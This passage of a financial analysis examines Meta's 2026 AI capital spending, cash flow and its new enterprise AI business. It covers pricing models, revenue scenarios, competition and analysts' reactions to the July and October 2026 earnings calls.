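Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, leaving $49 billion to $59 billion for the fourth quarter. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports operating cash flow of $32.8 billion in the third quarter. That would have to rise by about half to cover even $49 billion of spending, so free cash flow will probably be negative again.

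Meta can afford its spending for a while. It had $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, but it had borrowed about $25 billion that quarter. It bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. In January 2027 it plans to create a class of non-voting shares, which it can use to pay for investment, acquisitions and staff. Gerut also reports that a New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Meta plans to appeal. A privacy penalty that large is also bad publicity for a company that wants to handle other companies' data.

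Meta had planned most of its 2026 spending before it started the enterprise business. According to PYMNTS, its forecast early in the year was $115 billion to $135 billion, which it raised to $125 billion to $145 billion in the spring. Since then, only the lower end of the range has changed. So Meta would like Desai's customers to help pay for data centres that it didn't build for them.

The enterprise launch also seems to have added little to Meta's 2026 costs. In July, Meta forecast total expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for the year. 杨 gives the October forecast as $175 billion to $179 billion, and the legal charge almost exactly equals that $10 billion increase. Meta could still be hiring quickly, because a thousand enterprise salespeople at $400,000 each would cost $400 million a year, a tenth of the forecast's $4 billion range.

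### Revenue from outside advertising

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's third-quarter revenue, and about $1.54 billion, or 2.4%, came from other sources. Headsets and glasses brought in $443 million of that. The remaining $1.1 billion, which Meta calls "other revenue" from its apps, probably includes any enterprise sales.

| Quarter | Other revenue from Meta's apps | Growth on a year earlier |
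|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $583 million | |
| July to September 2025 | $690 million | |
| January to March 2026 | $884 million | 73% |
| April to June 2026 | $1,007 million | 73% |
| July to September 2026 | About $1,100 million | About 59% |

Susan Li, the chief financial officer, attributed the second quarter's growth mainly to paid messaging on WhatsApp and to subscriptions. Some of those subscribers are consumers, so businesses account for only part of this small revenue line. The third quarter ended two days after Meta announced Desai's appointment, so that quarter's $1.1 billion is a convenient baseline for measuring what he adds.

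Other revenue is growing quickly, but so is advertising. If other revenue grew by 59% a year for three more years, it would reach about $18 billion a year. If advertising also kept growing at its recent rate of 26%, other revenue would be only about 3% of the total. Desai could therefore build a business bigger than ServiceNow was when he left, and it would still be far from a second "pillar".

### What Zuckerberg told investors in July

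Two months before the hire, Zuckerberg described most of the plan to investors. According to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he listed APIs, business agents and other services for large customers, and "potentially selling compute directly". He said Meta was getting many offers for its computing capacity at a significant premium over what it had paid, but he expected a much higher margin from selling intelligence, meaning the output of Meta's models, than from selling the capacity.

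Zuckerberg's claim depends on Meta finding enough customers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chip costs Meta $2 an hour to own and run. If Meta rents it to another company for $3 an hour, it makes $1 an hour with almost no effort. If Meta instead uses the chip to run a model, it might sell the output for $6 an hour and spend another $1 an hour on engineers and support. It would then make $3 an hour if customers kept the chip busy all the time. At two-thirds busy, it would make $1, the same as renting, and at 40% it would lose 60 cents.

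The offers also give Meta a fallback if companies don't want its software, because it can rent out the chips as long as they remain scarce. Li expected capacity to stay tight for the foreseeable future. But Gerut quotes a forecast from Melissa Otto, who heads Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, that capital spending on technology infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If companies build that much, the premium could shrink.

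Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked why Meta was buying capacity from other companies while others were offering to buy Meta's. Zuckerberg answered that there is far less computing power than demand for it, and that it would be "foolish" to sell all of Meta's capacity for a short-term profit. Li added that even the core business had profitable uses for more capacity. Meta therefore can't use the computing time that goes to a bank's agent to improve its advertisements. A 1% increase in advertising revenue would be worth about $2.5 billion a year, so Desai will have strong competition for chips inside the company.

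Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the enterprise opportunity Meta could reach with its existing sales methods. Zuckerberg called business agents a natural extension of advertising, because they help the same companies reach the same customers. He said coding and productivity tools would need "somewhat of a new muscle", and promised to explain soon how Meta would build it. Desai's appointment looks like a large part of that explanation. Zuckerberg also said Meta was building these tools partly because it needed them itself, so some of the development cost would exist even without outside customers.

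Zuckerberg made these remarks before he had a new executive's appointment to defend, so they are better evidence of his intentions than anything he said at the launch. But he was talking to shareholders worried about the cost of AI, and he had good reason to mention every possible source of revenue. US securities law punishes executives who knowingly mislead investors, but it largely protects honest forecasts that turn out wrong, especially those qualified by words like "potentially".

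In July, Zuckerberg said that personal agents, more coding tools, larger models and some open models were on the way, and Meta had released all of them by mid-October. Meta must already have been well into developing them when he spoke. It is harder to predict how much money the enterprise business will make in five years, and he could be sincere about it and still be wrong. Neither executive said on the July call how much Meta would spend on enterprise sales or how long it would accept losses.

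### Ways to charge

Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would charge by subscription and by volume, and that he expected more products to work like its advertising, where businesses pay when Meta gets results for them. Meta also earns fees from WhatsApp messaging. If an agent performs poorly, the customer bears the loss under subscription or volume pricing, while Meta bears more of it when payment depends on results.

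| Way of charging | What the customer pays for | Who loses if the agent works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Access for a month or a year | Mostly the customer, until it cancels |
| Usage | The text, images or other work the model processes | The customer, which pays for failed attempts too |
| Messaging fees | Messages to its own customers | The customer, if the messages lead to nothing |
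| Results | A sale, a booking or a solved problem | Meta, which has already used the computing power |

Subscriptions are the easiest for both Meta and its customers to budget for, but the amount of work agents do varies widely. An employee who runs an agent all night may cost Meta far more than the monthly fee, while the fee for a colleague who never opens it is all profit. Charging for usage solves this problem but makes the customer's monthly bill unpredictable.

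Suppose a car-rental company's agent has 100,000 conversations a month. At 10 cents a conversation, Meta would earn $10,000. If Meta instead charged $3 per booking and 5% of conversations ended in one, it would earn $15,000. Raising that share to 7% would bring in another $6,000 from the same number of conversations. Charging per booking therefore gives Meta a strong reason to improve the agent and lets a cautious customer try it at little risk.

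It is hard to tell which results the agent caused. Li told investors about Movida, a Brazilian car-rental company with nearly 400 locations, whose agent lets customers choose and pay for a car on WhatsApp. Movida reported that daily bookings through WhatsApp rose 44% from a year earlier, and that the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help. These figures are encouraging, and better evidence than a count of installations. But some of those customers would otherwise have booked on Movida's website or by phone, and Movida would not want to pay Meta for them.

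Zuckerberg also said that charging for results would eventually let Meta run "an efficient auction over our compute", as it does with advertising space. When chips are scarce, Meta could give them to the businesses that expect to earn the most from them. An auction might suit a shop that can wait an hour for its agent to write a sales report, but a large customer such as a bank would want a guarantee that its help desk will work on the busiest day of the year, whatever others bid. Meta would probably need ordinary contracts for customers like that.

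### How much Meta would have to sell

Enterprise revenue doesn't have to cover all of Meta's capital expenditure, since much of that spending supports advertising and consumer products. The following illustration shows how much yearly revenue would cover part of it, using $140 billion, the middle of Meta's forecast for 2026, as one year's capital expenditure. The margin is the share of revenue left after electricity, support, sales and other running costs. The cost of data centres and chips isn't deducted, because capital expenditure already includes it.

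Meta would need $14 billion after running costs to cover 10% of $140 billion. At a 50% margin, that would require $28 billion in revenue.

| Share of capital expenditure | Revenue needed at a 30% margin | At a 50% margin | At a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ($1.4 billion) | $4.7 billion | $2.8 billion | $2 billion |
| 5% ($7 billion) | $23.3 billion | $14 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% ($14 billion) | $46.7 billion | $28 billion | $20 billion |

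Desai has never run a business with close to $28 billion in revenue. An enterprise business that size would bring in more than six times Meta's current annualized "other revenue" and about nine times MongoDB's revenue.

The table is a harsh test, though, because it assumes one year's sales must pay for equipment that lasts longer than a year. If the equipment lasts five years, Meta could recover the same $14 billion at $2.8 billion a year, which would take $5.6 billion in annual revenue at a 50% margin. To also earn a 10% annual return, Meta would need about $7.4 billion. That is ambitious but possible for a successful business after several years. However, that revenue would pay for only a tenth of the equipment Meta bought in 2026, and Meta will presumably buy a lot more in 2027.

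### What Li said in October

On 21 October Li told investors she hoped the enterprise business would become a "new diversified recurring revenue stream". Estrada reports that Li expected businesses to use agents for software development, productivity, sales, marketing and customer service. Zuckerberg had described similar uses in July. Estrada does not mention renting out computing capacity, which took up a good deal of the July call.

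Li's most cautious statement was that Meta would invest more as customers showed they wanted the products. This probably applies to salespeople, engineers and marketing, which Meta can add gradually. It can't apply to data centres in the same way. In July Li had said that Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027, and that it would keep its options open for 2028 by securing land, power and buildings first and deciding on chips later. Enterprise demand could therefore affect how many chips Meta buys for 2028, but Meta committed to much of the earlier spending before it had significant enterprise sales.

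Better efficiency might free some capacity sooner. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg planned to make Muse use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year, and hoped it would be very profitable within several years. The efficiency gain would free nine-tenths of the chips that run Muse if its workload stayed the same, which is unlikely. Zuckerberg said on the October call that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse agents within six weeks, and he wants billions to use them.

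Li gave no revenue target or date for the business to become profitable. This is sensible for a unit less than a month old, but it leaves investors little to hold her to. A forecast of enterprise revenue for 2027 would be much stronger evidence of confidence, because missing it would hurt Meta.

### Is the market locked down?

Li also argued that traditional enterprise companies don't have this market "locked down". One competitor, Google Cloud, sells AI, rented computing and office software. According to Fortune's *Meta revenue soars but so do AI expenses* (2025), it had revenue of $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 34%. That was 22 times Meta's other revenue in the same quarter. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had grown by about $3.9 billion in a year, three and a half times Meta's current quarterly other revenue.

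A market that grows this fast has room for new suppliers. Google entered cloud computing well after Amazon, and its cloud business didn't report a quarterly operating profit until 2023. Google is a fair precedent for Meta because it also made most of its money from advertising and had to learn how to sell to large companies, which can take a long time.

Existing contracts are much harder to win. ServiceNow's renewal rate was 98% when Desai left, which means customers cancelled only about 2% of the contract value up for renewal, too little for a new supplier to build much of a business on. Meta will have to compete mainly for money that companies haven't yet committed, and established suppliers have an advantage there too. Microsoft and Salesforce can offer an agent to customers who already keep their documents or sales records with them, and may be able to add it to an existing contract.

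Li is probably right about the traditional companies, but they are only part of the competition. The young companies she cited as successful newcomers are now selling to the same customers. OpenAI's subsidiary for placing engineers with customers started with more than $4 billion in investment, about as much as Meta's apps earn in a year from everything except advertising. Salesforce's 1,000 engineers for this work would cost $300 million a year if each cost $300,000. Meta can easily afford to match either commitment, but money can't make up for the head start its rivals have in learning what goes wrong when a large company starts using agents.

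Developers are the most open to a new supplier because they can switch easily between APIs. But the steady income Li wants would come from customers with long contracts and agents connected to many internal systems, who are the hardest for a late entrant to win.

Meta's record with Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and glasses division, suggests that Zuckerberg might be patient. The division lost $4.1 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million, after years of similar losses. Zuckerberg closed Workplace, which cost far less, so he is evidently more patient with projects he considers central to Meta's future. But Meta expects Reality Labs' losses to fall from $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027, and Gerut reports that Meta is moving some of the division's money to AI.

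### What analysts think

Analysts have said more about Meta's AI spending than about its enterprise plan. In October 2025 Kanchwala considered the advertising business exceptionally strong but warned of an "avalanche" of AI costs. There is a good case that the spending pays for itself largely through advertising. In July 2026 Li said that improvements to Meta's advertising models had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3%. If the case is right, enterprise sales would be extra income, and the data centres would not be wasted even if those sales failed.

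On the July call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which of the new businesses would be the first to show a measurable, material return on Meta's investment in 2026 and 2027. Zuckerberg didn't pick one and said he expected meaningful growth in all of them. Before the October results, Otto wrote that investors still wanted a clearer explanation of how the spending would benefit shareholders. She put analysts' average forecast for Meta's 2026 capital expenditure at about $140 billion, up more than $14 billion since April.

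Ross Sandler of Barclays said that Muse Spark 1.1 offered close to the best quality available for its price, but was at the cheaper, less intelligent end of the market. Zuckerberg replied that Meta wanted to compete at both ends and was training larger models. Muse Wonder, released in October, partly addresses Sandler's concern, though Meta's rivals have since moved ahead again.

Investors were more relaxed about the spending in October 2026 than they had been a year earlier. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) describes the shares plunging after Zuckerberg said he would spend even more on AI. In 2026, quarterly capital expenditure had almost doubled and free cash flow was negative, yet the shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading. Gerut attributes the rise to revenue growth and the early success of Meta's new AI tools. Meta's revenue had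 beaten forecasts by more than $1 billion. Its apps earned roughly that much from everything except advertising in the quarter, so the enterprise business can have contributed little to the extra revenue.
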